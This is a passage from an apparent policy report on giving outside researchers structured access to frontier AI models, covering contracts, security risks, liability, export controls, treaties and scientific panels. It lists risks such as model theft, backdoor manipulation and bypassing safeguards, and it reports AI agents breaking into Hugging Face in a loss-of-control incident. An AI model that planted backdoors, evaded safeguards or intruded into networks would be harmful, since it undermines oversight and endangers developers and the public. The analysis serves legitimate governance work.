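Some developers' contracts already bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to one that Reuters saw. If "confidential" covers everything a researcher learns, the company can veto the paper. A list of protected categories, like Anthropic's, is safer for researchers, but even a short list can come to cover more material in practice. California has sued OpenAI over incidents involving its agents, ITPro reports, and a company in a lawsuit may have many more documents it can call legally privileged.

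The developers and evaluators also discussed having company staff watch embedded teams at work and banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Charnock and colleagues had warned that evaluators might carry know-how between developers, so the ban makes some sense for people who see training methods or model internals. For a team that only sends prompts, it would protect very little and prevent useful comparisons between companies' models.

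News coverage of the autumn agreements has focused on access and publication rather than on who owns the results. Universities have long shared results with companies, and the UK's Lambert Toolkit, a set of template research contracts, includes a version in which the university owns the results and the company gets a licence to use them. Under a similar arrangement, researchers could own their papers, code and test questions, while the developer kept the model and any altered copies of it. The developer would be free to use the findings to fix its model, but the team should be able to keep some test questions private for an agreed period so that the developer can't train on them.

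### The threats behind the security clause

Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks in giving outsiders access:

- theft of the model, either by copying its weights or by training an imitation on its answers;
- reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model;
- manipulation, which changes the model itself, for instance by adding a hidden backdoor;
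- bypassing the model's safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen credentials;
- access that remains open after the project ends.

An eighth category, weaponisation, covers what an attacker might then do with the model.

Several of these have happened, though not always during research. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without adequately restricting copies, and the full model appeared on a public file-sharing network. In 2025 attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to copy large amounts of its customers' data. METR, which evaluates AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

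The Access–Risk Matrix in the same RUSI paper rates each type of access against these risks. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access helps an attacker but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes little. The two columns below compare sending prompts with changing a model's internals, including by fine-tuning.

| Risk | Sending prompts | Changing internals |
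|---|---|---|
| Theft | Medium | Medium |
| Reconstruction | Low | Not applicable |
| Manipulation | Not applicable | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium |
| Access that stays open | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on research, public incidents and expert workshops, and call them indicative. They aren't probabilities, so a clearinghouse shouldn't add them up to get a score. The matrix has no separate row for helpful-only models. The "high" rating for bypassing safeguards hardly applies to the political scientists' persuasion study, because its model has few safeguards left to bypass. The clearinghouse would have to assume a greater danger of weaponisation than the matrix shows.

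### Duties for two projects

Two projects from the previous section show how the duties might differ. One needs only prompts and output probabilities to check whether updates to a released model make false answers about voting more likely. The other tests whether fine-tuning removes a model's safety training. The duties below mostly adapt controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend.

| Duty | Voting study, low risk | Fine-tuning study, high risk |
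|---|---|---|
| Login | Individual accounts with two-step login | Individual accounts with physical security keys |
| Workplace | Ordinary university computers | An isolated environment that blocks downloads of the model |
| Checks before access | Short training and a named contact | A security assessment of the host and screening of staff |
| Monitoring | Automatic alerts for unusual use | Alerts, plus a security officer's review of each session |
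| Use of the model | No training of rival models on its answers | The same, and work only on a separate copy |
| End of project | Accounts expire automatically | Accounts expire after each round, and the host certifies that it has deleted the data |

The separate copy is an addition to the controls listed by Hurel and colleagues. They rate manipulation as a high risk when outsiders can change a model, but their table of controls has no row for manipulation. The table does recommend isolated fine-tuning, but as a defence against safety bypasses. The developer should never offer the copy to customers and should delete it after the study, which would also remove any backdoor planted in it during the research.

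Strict duties for every project would be simpler to administer, but they would keep out small teams. They would also add little protection in the voting study, where much of the team's access is no more dangerous than an ordinary customer's.

### Incidents and endings

Researchers and developers both have to report incidents. Researchers would report a stolen password or a leaked file to the developer and the clearinghouse at the same time. The developer would tell researchers if it changed the model, found a fault in the filters or suffered a breach that exposed their data. Hurel and colleagues also want researchers to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. The clearinghouse should get a copy, because otherwise a developer could ignore an alarming report.

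The template could include the emergency freeze described under vetting. The developer would then have three working days to produce evidence. If the clearinghouse found no misuse, the team would regain the access time it lost.

Developers must be able to leave the scheme too. In its four-company pilot, METR offered participants a "silent exit option". That may have persuaded cautious companies to join, but it would work badly for a permanent clearinghouse, because a developer could withdraw just before an awkward result and nobody outside would know. The agreement could instead require a departing developer to give six months' notice, finish current projects and let the clearinghouse announce its departure. Researchers would keep the right to publish what they had already found.

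### Who pays for a $50 million leak

Suppose a researcher's stolen laptop exposes a developer's secrets and causes $50 million of damage. The contract caps the university's liability at $1 million and insurance pays another $10 million, leaving $39 million unpaid. In the table, the researchers' side could still raise $4 million, and the clearinghouse has a $5 million reserve. All these figures are illustrative.

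An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. The table shows how much each party would pay, in millions of dollars, depending on who had promised to cover the remaining $39 million.

| Who gives the indemnity | University and researchers | Insurer | Clearinghouse | State | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| Researchers | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Clearinghouse | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 34 |
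| State | 1 | 10 | 0 | 39 | 0 |

An indemnity from the researchers would cancel most of the benefit of the university's cap. The researchers would owe the whole $39 million and could go bankrupt, yet the developer would recover only $4 million. Even a well-funded evaluator would struggle to cover this loss, which is more than half of the around $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026. Few universities would let their staff sign such a clause.

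The clearinghouse's promise is worth little more unless somebody funds it. A single leak would empty its reserve and might end access for every other team. Developers could agree to share large losses, as American reactor owners do for nuclear accidents. If six developers joined the scheme, each of them, including the one that suffered the leak, would pay $6.5 million towards the $39 million. Careful developers might object to sharing losses caused by a careless one.

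The state is the only one of the three that could reliably pay. Britain already does something similar for museums. The government promises to compensate owners for loss or damage, so museums can borrow paintings they couldn't afford to insure. The owner and the government can agree on a painting's value before the loan, but a developer would put a price on its secret after losing it. The template should therefore set a maximum claim for each project in advance. It should also exclude losses caused by unfavourable findings, so that developers can't claim compensation for bad publicity.

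The cost to taxpayers would depend on how likely this loss is, which nobody knows. The staffing estimate was based on 40 high-risk projects a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the loss, the state would pay an average of $1.56 million a year, or $156,000 if the chance were 1 in 10,000. A developer with complete protection would have less reason to secure its own systems, so it should bear the first part of any loss. If that share were $5 million, the state would pay $34 million in the example.

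The insurance policy also needs careful wording. An ordinary liability policy pays only what the insured party owes, and the university owes no more than $1 million. To get the other $10 million, the clearinghouse would have to buy a policy that compensated the developer directly. Many cyber policies exclude some attacks by foreign states, which are among the thieves developers fear most. If the insurer refused to pay for that reason, the uncovered loss would rise from $39 million to $49 million.

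The cap limits only what the three signatories can claim from one another, and it shouldn't protect a researcher who leaks secrets on purpose. If a thief used a leaked helpful-only model to attack a hospital, the hospital could still sue the university for far more than $1 million. Tests can also harm outsiders without a leak. ITPro has linked incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" at Irregular, a company that tests AI models. A state indemnity would need to cover outsiders' claims too, or the university's lawyers would have good reason to refuse to sign.

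## Access across borders

The developer's government can forbid a project even after the developer, the clearinghouse and the university have all signed the standard agreement. Suppose the political scientists, who work at an American university, recruit a colleague in Toronto and a German doctoral student who is in the United States on a student visa. Even if the clearinghouse vets them and the developer accepts them, the US government may still require a licence before either gets access to the model. An international clearinghouse would have this problem with most of its researchers, so it would need the consent of every state where frontier developers are based.

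### The June directive

On 12 June 2026, three days after it launched Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model with some safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

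Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald based on a copy of his letter. It's less clear what prompted him to act that week. Anthropic understood that the government had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws that were already known. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the tip came from Amazon.

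Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. In July he told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Four members of Congress had already asked for the technical evidence in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), but the department doesn't seem to have published any. Kessler also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, as they would an export licence application.

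The government withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June a second letter dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. A research team that was using Fable would have lost about 12 working days, more than half of the 20 that Charnock and colleagues recommend for tests before a launch. The directive made no exception for allies, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards.

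### What is known about Britain's exclusion

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the British institute test it first. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

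The reported White House request is harder to confirm because the sources are unnamed. Politico wrote in late September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to send new models to US testers before British ones. One of Politico's sources, a senior US official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

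Nobody has shown that the request caused the exclusion in early September. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it did, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. That test fits the supposed policy only if US testers had finished with Astra first.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that Britain had worked with the US government to keep its early access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that,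 when asked whether this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By early December neither government seemed to have published any terms, which leaves Britain with only a minister's statement that it can test the next models and no document to cite if the White House reverses its position again.

### When a prompt counts as an export

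Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The Toronto colleague couldn't avoid the rule by flying to the American university, and the German student is already subject to it.

The June directive applied the same idea to the use of a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this may not work, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a person who sends a prompt sees only the answer, while the weights and source code stay on the developer's machines. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

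The department could reply that access does give away the technology, because a rival can train an imitation on enough of a model's answers. But the rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. This is a good argument for also excluding ordinary prompting, but a weaker one for excluding access to a model's activations, which reveal much more about the weights.

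A customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, in which the export is the model's answer rather than the model itself. An answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop something the rules already restrict. This avoids the problem of "release", because the user receives the answer. The theory would rarely affect the political scientists, whose model writes messages about elections. It would be more likely to affect the cyberattack team from the first section, or anyone testing whether a model can help design a chemical weapon. It would also be hard to apply, because nobody knows whether an answer needs a licence until the model has written it.

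A new rule that took effect on 19 November requires data centres to get a licence before giving companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo remote use of large amounts of advanced computing power. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), they also need one if the remote access is used to train or supply models for those companies. The rule does not affect the Toronto colleague. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously said that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, so its older advice on remote access now looks less dependable.

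No general rule on foreign access to models seems to have followed the June letter. Kessler told the House committee that developers who ignored the voluntary process now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A clearinghouse would have to plan for another letter like the one in June.

### How other industries manage foreign staff

Chip makers, defence contractors and universities have employed foreign researchers under the deemed-export rule for decades. They use technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that AI developers use such plans too. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-evaluation.

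The screening gets stricter as the access gets more dangerous. Under Just Security's version, most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for weapons or cyber capabilities, would also answer questions about their travel, finances and contacts in certain countries. The few who can move model weights or switch off safeguards would face the strictest checks. The German student would probably need at least the middle level of screening, and perhaps the strictest if the model is helpful-only.

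Nationality alone need not decide whether a researcher gets access. US defence export rules allow some transfers to foreign employees if their employer has screened them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, or if they hold a security clearance from the government of the employer's country. But under the same rules, US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A developer might therefore have to keep a Chinese researcher away from tests meant to draw out weapons information, however well the researcher did in the vetting. A clearinghouse should tell applicants this before they spend weeks on a proposal.

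These plans would need two changes to work for a clearinghouse. Just Security proposes that developers log users' prompts and the model's answers, because a model can produce controlled information on demand. In the research interface described earlier, the clearinghouse would keep those logs instead, so that the developer couldn't read a critical study in progress. The export authority would also have to accept logs kept by someone other than the developer.

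The plans also depend on an employer who can question and dismiss staff. The clearinghouse would not have that power over a professor in Toronto, so it would need her university or the Canadian government to do the checks and to act if she broke the rules.

### From a memorandum to a treaty

A memorandum between government institutes is the easiest instrument to arrange. The US and UK institutes signed one in April 2024 and jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year. A memorandum can set out how two institutes share methods and staff, but it is usually not binding. If Politico's report is right, the 2024 memorandum did not stop the White House from putting US testers first.

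Mutual recognition of vetting goes further, because each state agrees to accept the other's checks on researchers. If Canada had cleared the Toronto colleague, the US authorities wouldn't repeat the vetting. About 30 countries already accept each other's security certificates for computer products under an arrangement called Common Criteria, though only up to a modest level of testing. States could similarly accept each other's vetting of researchers who only want to prompt released models, and keep their own checks for deeper access. Recognition would settle whether a researcher is trustworthy, but the host state could still bar everyone abroad from using the model.

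In a host-state agreement, a state with frontier developers would make binding promises to the clearinghouse. The most useful promise would be a standing export authorisation. The letter of 26 June is a possible template, since it exempted organisations together with their foreign employees. A clearinghouse could ask for a similar exemption, with approved researchers treated as its employees. It should also ask for several months' notice before the state withdraws the authorisation.

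States sometimes break such agreements. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa to address the UN in New York, despite its agreement with the UN, and the General Assembly moved the debate to Geneva. Moving wouldn't help a clearinghouse, because the developers would still be in the country it left.

A treaty would bind several states at once and could create the clearinghouse, as the CERN Convention created a laboratory. It would need at least the five clauses below. The middle column is illustrative, and the right-hand column gives the nearest rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states.

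| Clause | What a treaty on model access could say | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Access duty | Each state passes a law that makes its developers admit approved researchers, and exempts this access from export licences | Each state passes laws to carry out the treaty and names a national authority |
| Immunity | Nobody can seize the clearinghouse's records or sue its staff for official work | Inspectors have immunity, which the director-general can waive |
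| Confidentiality | Staff and researchers protect listed secrets, and researchers may publish the rest | Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave |
| National security | A state may withhold a model for a fixed time, and must give its reasons to a small panel with security clearance | A state may shield sensitive items, but must try to answer the inspectors' question another way |
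| Disputes | A panel rules within weeks, and access to released models continues meanwhile | States negotiate, and may go to the International Court of Justice if both agree |

The access duty has to be written into national law because a treaty alone may not bind a private company. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations have no force in American courts until Congress enacts them.

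Immunity protects researchers as well as staff. Without it, a developer could ask a court for the logs of a study it disliked. But immunity could leave a developer with nobody to sue if its secret leaked. Congress faced this problem with chemical inspections, and in 1998 it let companies claim damages from the US government for harm that international inspectors cause. A treaty on models could require every host state to do the same, which would provide the state indemnity discussed in the previous section.

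The national security clause would be the hardest to negotiate. The same American law of 1998 lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. If a treaty on models allowed that, the June directive would have been legal under it. A time limit and a duty to give reasons would discourage refusals, but a state with frontier developers would probably insist on making the final decision.

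### How inspectors protect industrial secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, under rules that are close to structured access. Its standard safeguards agreement allows it to request only the information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the documents on the state's premises without taking them away. The state can also reject individual inspectors.

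The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, has to inspect commercial plants that have trade secrets to protect. It classifies the information it collects by sensitivity. During a challenge inspection, which one state can demand of another at short notice, the site may cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether particular listed chemicals are present. These measures let inspectors find out whether a plant is making a nerve agent without learning how it makes its pesticide.

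A clearinghouse could borrow the classification system and the secrecy agreements, but a developer couldn't protect a model by logging off the computer, because the model is what the researchers want to study. Limiting the answers researchers receive would work for some projects. An evaluator, for example, might learn only whether a model scored above a certain threshold on a hacking test. The political scientists, however, have to read the messages to understand why people found them persuasive.

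The clearinghouse would also differ from the IAEA and the OPCW in who receives the information. Those agencies employ their inspectors and can discipline them, and most of what the inspectors see remains confidential. The clearinghouse would give access to outsiders who intend to publish. An inspectorate with its own salaried testers would be a closer match, but it would leave out independent researchers.

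The duties would also fall on different states. Under the nuclear treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily. A treaty on models would put nearly all of its obligations on the few states that have frontier developers, and most other members would only benefit. The chemical treaty has the same rules for everyone, which made it easier for governments to defend at home, but it still took more than four years to come into force after states began signing it in January 1993. If a treaty on models took as long, the models at the frontier when states signed it would probably be obsolete before anyone had a right to test them.

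An international body can also attract spies. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters. A clearinghouse that held credentials for several frontier models would be at least as attractive a target.

### Proliferation and dependence

States that have the models worry about who else might get them. The US official quoted by Politico wanted to secure American systems before partners saw a new model. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, every additional institution that receives it early, even an honest one, is another place from which someone could steal it. This risk doesn't justify a ban on everyone abroad, and it hardly applies to a persuasion study of a model that is already on sale.

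States without frontier developers want the same head start. Narayan told his London audience that Britain would use AI "to find weaknesses within government systems before attackers exploit them". If American testers always test models first, British systems stay unpatched for longer, and Britain has to rely on a foreign government's account of how dangerous a model is.

RUSI argues that the June cut-off strengthened the case for "AI sovereignty", because allies learned that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. British defence companies, including BAE Systems, had just announced plans for a national frontier model. Other countries may turn to models with open weights, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers can study such a model without anyone's consent, but they can't learn from it how persuasive or dangerous a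 closed American model is.

The United States would gain from providing reliable access, since each sudden ban gives its customers a reason to leave. This may be other states' best argument, because they have few frontier models to offer in return. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the UK to be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards" and plans to make this the main focus of its G20 presidency. Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", so a treaty that includes the United States looks unlikely for now.

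A host-state agreement limited to released models would be easier to get. The Toronto colleague could then send prompts to the public version under a standing authorisation, but access to the helpful-only version would still need a decision from the US government. The clearinghouse should publish how many of its approved researchers each government turns away, so that outsiders can distinguish those refusals from the clearinghouse's own.

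## Access for international scientific panels

Most governments will never test a frontier model themselves. Many rely on international panels of scientists to learn what the newest models can do, and these panels work mainly from published research. A clearinghouse would help the panels indirectly, because the researchers it approved would publish papers that the panels could cite. The panels could also ask for direct access to unreleased models or to the evidence about them.

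The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are the obvious candidates for access. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

### What the two bodies do

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

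| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise the science on advanced, general-purpose AI and its risks | Assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Members | Independent experts (96 for the first full edition), with advisers from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 40 experts from 37 countries, serving for three years |
| Final say on the text | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
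| Timetable | Roughly yearly since an interim report in May 2024 | Yearly, with short briefs in between |
| Latest work | Second full report, February 2026 | First report, July 2026, and briefs in September and November |
| Evidence | Published sources, not all peer-reviewed | Existing research |
| Right to model access | Apparently none | None in its founding resolution |

The advisory group's members come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The best account of the report's evidence is *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which the Carnegie Endowment published after a workshop it held with Oxford's Martin School. The paper found that the report had no mechanism for using proprietary or classified data. Later editions don't seem to have one either.

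The first full International AI Safety Report was already written when OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model it had not yet released, shortly before the report came out in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, added a note about the results, but he had to rely on what OpenAI had chosen to announce.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the UN panel to synthesise and analyse "existing research" and allows it to consult outside experts informally. The resolution doesn't mention access to models or company data. The EU's scientific panel is in a slightly better position because it can ask the European Commission to demand information from a developer.

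### The case for letting them see more

Published research describes models that developers have already surpassed. The July report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was about two months behind even the public models, because its chart of test scores stopped in the spring. If the best internal models are another three to six months ahead, which is the guess in *Model access for third-parties*, the report's evidence was five to eight months behind them when it came out. The next annual report is due for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. By then, governments relying on the July report would be using evidence 15 to 18 months behind the best internal models.

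Access to internal models would remove only three to six months of that delay. Publishing more often would help more, and the UN panel has started to do so with its briefs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes, however, that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

Developers also choose what to disclose, and frequent publication would not change that. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) complained in its July report that government experts mostly receive the test data developers decide to share. It added that trusted outside evaluators need deeper access to closed models to check some methods for detecting dishonesty in them. The panel cited Bengio's other report for part of this argument, so the two bodies' agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

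The panel's first brief, published in September, examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it shows how much the panel depends on other people's access. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that the conditions for losing control of AI had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the brief counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had published the same figures in August, after OpenAI let it investigate. If OpenAI had refused, the panel would have had much less to assess.

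Few people have asked for the panels to get more than this. Pouget and colleagues wanted trusted intermediaries to pass company data to scientists. When the September brief came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from developers and safety institutes to engage with the panel. Some 22 national leaders called that month for "qualified evaluators" to get sufficient access, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, but that phrase fits testing organisations better than a panel that reviews research. Nobody seems to have proposed giving panel members their own accounts on unreleased models.

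### How the climate panel manages without access

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for international scientific panels, but it has no privileged access. It mainly assesses peer-reviewed papers, and representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The process takes five to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI models that stay at the frontier for a few months.

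The IPCC can work this way because other people produce and publish the evidence it needs. Research centres in many countries run climate models, and since the 1990s they have carried out agreed experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project and put the output in public archives. An IPCC author who doubts one centre's result can download the data and compare it with the others.

The IPCC assesses published research rather than conducting its own. An AI panel can't do the same for unreleased models, because a few companies own them, each company runs its own tests, and nobody outside can repeat those tests. The IPCC's example therefore supports separating assessment from research only where others can do the research and publish it.

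A clearinghouse would bring AI researchers closer to the position of climate scientists. The UN panel's July report already cites a laboratory study in which a model trained to persuade shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. If the political scientists got access to a new model and published their persuasion study, the panel could cite that too without its members needing access to the model, and readers could check the method.

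The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation is another precedent. Governments supply it with data and review its drafts, but they do not approve the drafts and have no veto over its conclusions. Most governments, however, have no data on unreleased AI models to supply. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this arrangement would suit AI, partly because radiation science changes slowly and the committee has only 31 member countries.

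### Secrecy and rival states

The strongest objection to privileged access is that readers could not check the results. On the day of the July report, Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, argued in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) that science has to be published, debated, scrutinised and revised. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had advised the UN panel to release its working groups' reports as public drafts, but outsiders could find few mistakes in a draft if its main evidence were confidential.

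Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* asks the UN panel to publish how it weighs evidence and what it does when members disagree. Secret evidence would make both harder to explain. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the panel includes a finding only if it has broad scientific consensus. If only four of the 40 members had seen the evidence for a finding, the other 36 would have to trust their colleagues' assessment in order to agree.

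A developer would probably also want to approve any passage based on its secrets. The United Nations' *FAQ* says the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so such approval would give the developer a power over the text that the UN doesn't have.

The panel's membership would worry developers and their governments, because it includes two Americans, two Chinese nationals, and members from Russia and Iran. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government, but these commitments don't amount to a security clearance. An American developer would still need its government's consent to show them a controlled model. The US government has already objected to the panel. The Inquirer reported that its representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that are open to authoritarian influence.

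Showing the evidence only to members from friendly countries would satisfy some of these concerns but split the panel. Governments elsewhere would have little reason to accept a finding based on evidence their own experts weren't allowed to examine.

Rivalry between companies also complicates access. Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, is on the UN panel, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. OpenAI would probably not want her to read its internal test results. The UN resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't say when they must recuse themselves, so any access scheme would need a rule on recusal.

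A panel that summarises research doesn't have to run tests. Pouget and colleagues wanted even their proposed independent report on advanced AI to keep synthesising existing work. Running tests would take experts' time, and the panel would have to judge its own results alongside everyone else's. These are good reasons for a panel not to run its own tests, but they don't rule out asking someone else to run a test the panel needs.

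### One question put through four designs

Suppose governments ask an international scientific panel whether any unreleased model can take over a company's computer network without human help. The panel chooses a set of simulated networks and defines success as gaining control of the main server. Of the four developers with unreleased models, three agree to cooperate and one declines.

The panel can answer yes if one model succeeds once, but to answer no it would need evidence about every unreleased model. Because the fourth developer refused access, the panel cannot give a complete no, however good its access to the other three developers' models.

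A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance of thirty failures in a row is about 4%. A 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry, so any report of failure should include the number of attempts.

In this invented example, the three developers each ran 30 attempts. Model B succeeded three times, and the other two models never did.

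The simplest design is a confidential briefing. Developers' staff present their results, members ask questions, and everyone agrees what the panel may repeat. The UN panel could probably do this now under its power to consult experts informally. But Model B's developer could truthfully say that its model "cannot reliably" take over a network, and members might never hear about the three successes. If they did, they might not be allowed to report them. A briefing could still help the panel decide what to ask for in writing. A written statement that anyone may quote would be more useful to readers than a fuller account that members have to keep secret.

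In a supervised reading room, a few members would study the original test records at the developer's office or a safety institute. They could take notes, which a security officer would check, but could not make copies. They would find Model B's three successes, and might notice that some failures happened only because the test ended too soon. But they would see only the tests the developer had run and the records it had kept. The visits would also take time, and the UN panel met in person only once, for three days, while working on its July report, and more than 60 times online.

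A safety institute could instead answer the question on the panel's behalf. The panel would publish its question, the tasks and the definition of success before testing began. The institute would then run the tests under its own agreements with developers and publish the answer, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If Model B succeeded in four of the institute's 30 attempts, for example, the published result would be existing research, which the UN panel may cite without a change to its mandate.

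Pouget and colleagues thought safety institutes were well placed to act as intermediaries, and Finlay wants to link the institutes' work with the UN panel's. The International AI Safety Report already has close ties to Britain's institute, which tests unreleased models and hosted the report's first edition. Some of the people supporting the report may therefore have known things that it couldn't cite.

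An institute can answer questions only about models it can access. The British institute could not have answered a question about Mythos 5.1 before the model launched. The American institute may have better access, but its government has rejected the panel's authority. An institute might also avoid awkward questions to keep developers' goodwill, but announcing the question in advance would at least make a refusal visible.

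With direct access, the panel would have its own salaried testers, with credentials for each developer's model. They could investigate unexpected results and try better tools. In the example, they connect Model B to improved hacking software, and the model succeeds in nine of 30 attempts, more than either the developer or the institute found.

A testing team within the UN panel would be the hardest design to set up. The panel's secretariat mostly provides logistics and drafting help, and the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation have contributed, but a testing team would need engineers, secure computers and permanent funding. The panel's mandate would have to cover new tests as well as existing research. The team would also duplicate much of what the safety institutes do.

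The table shows what the panel could honestly publish under each design. Every statement would also have to say that a fourth developer declined.

| Design | What the panel could publish | Whom readers would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential briefing | "Three developers told us that none of their unreleased models can do this reliably." | The developers |
| Supervised reading room | "Our members read the records of 90 attempts on three unreleased models. One model succeeded three times." | The members who went, and the developers who kept the records |
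| Safety institute | "An institute tested three unreleased models on tasks we chose. One succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts." | The institute, unless a second one repeats the test |
| Direct access | "Our staff tested three unreleased models. With better tools, one succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts." | The panel's own staff |

None of these statements names Model B, but people might guess which model it is. If only one of the three developers is known to be about to launch a powerful new model, people will infer that "one succeeded" refers to that model. The panel could publish several answers together, which would hide the company better but delay the warning. A short delay would be reasonable if defenders needed time to fix their systems. An independent reader could rule on disputed secrets, as under the standard agreement.

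### Which panel should ask first

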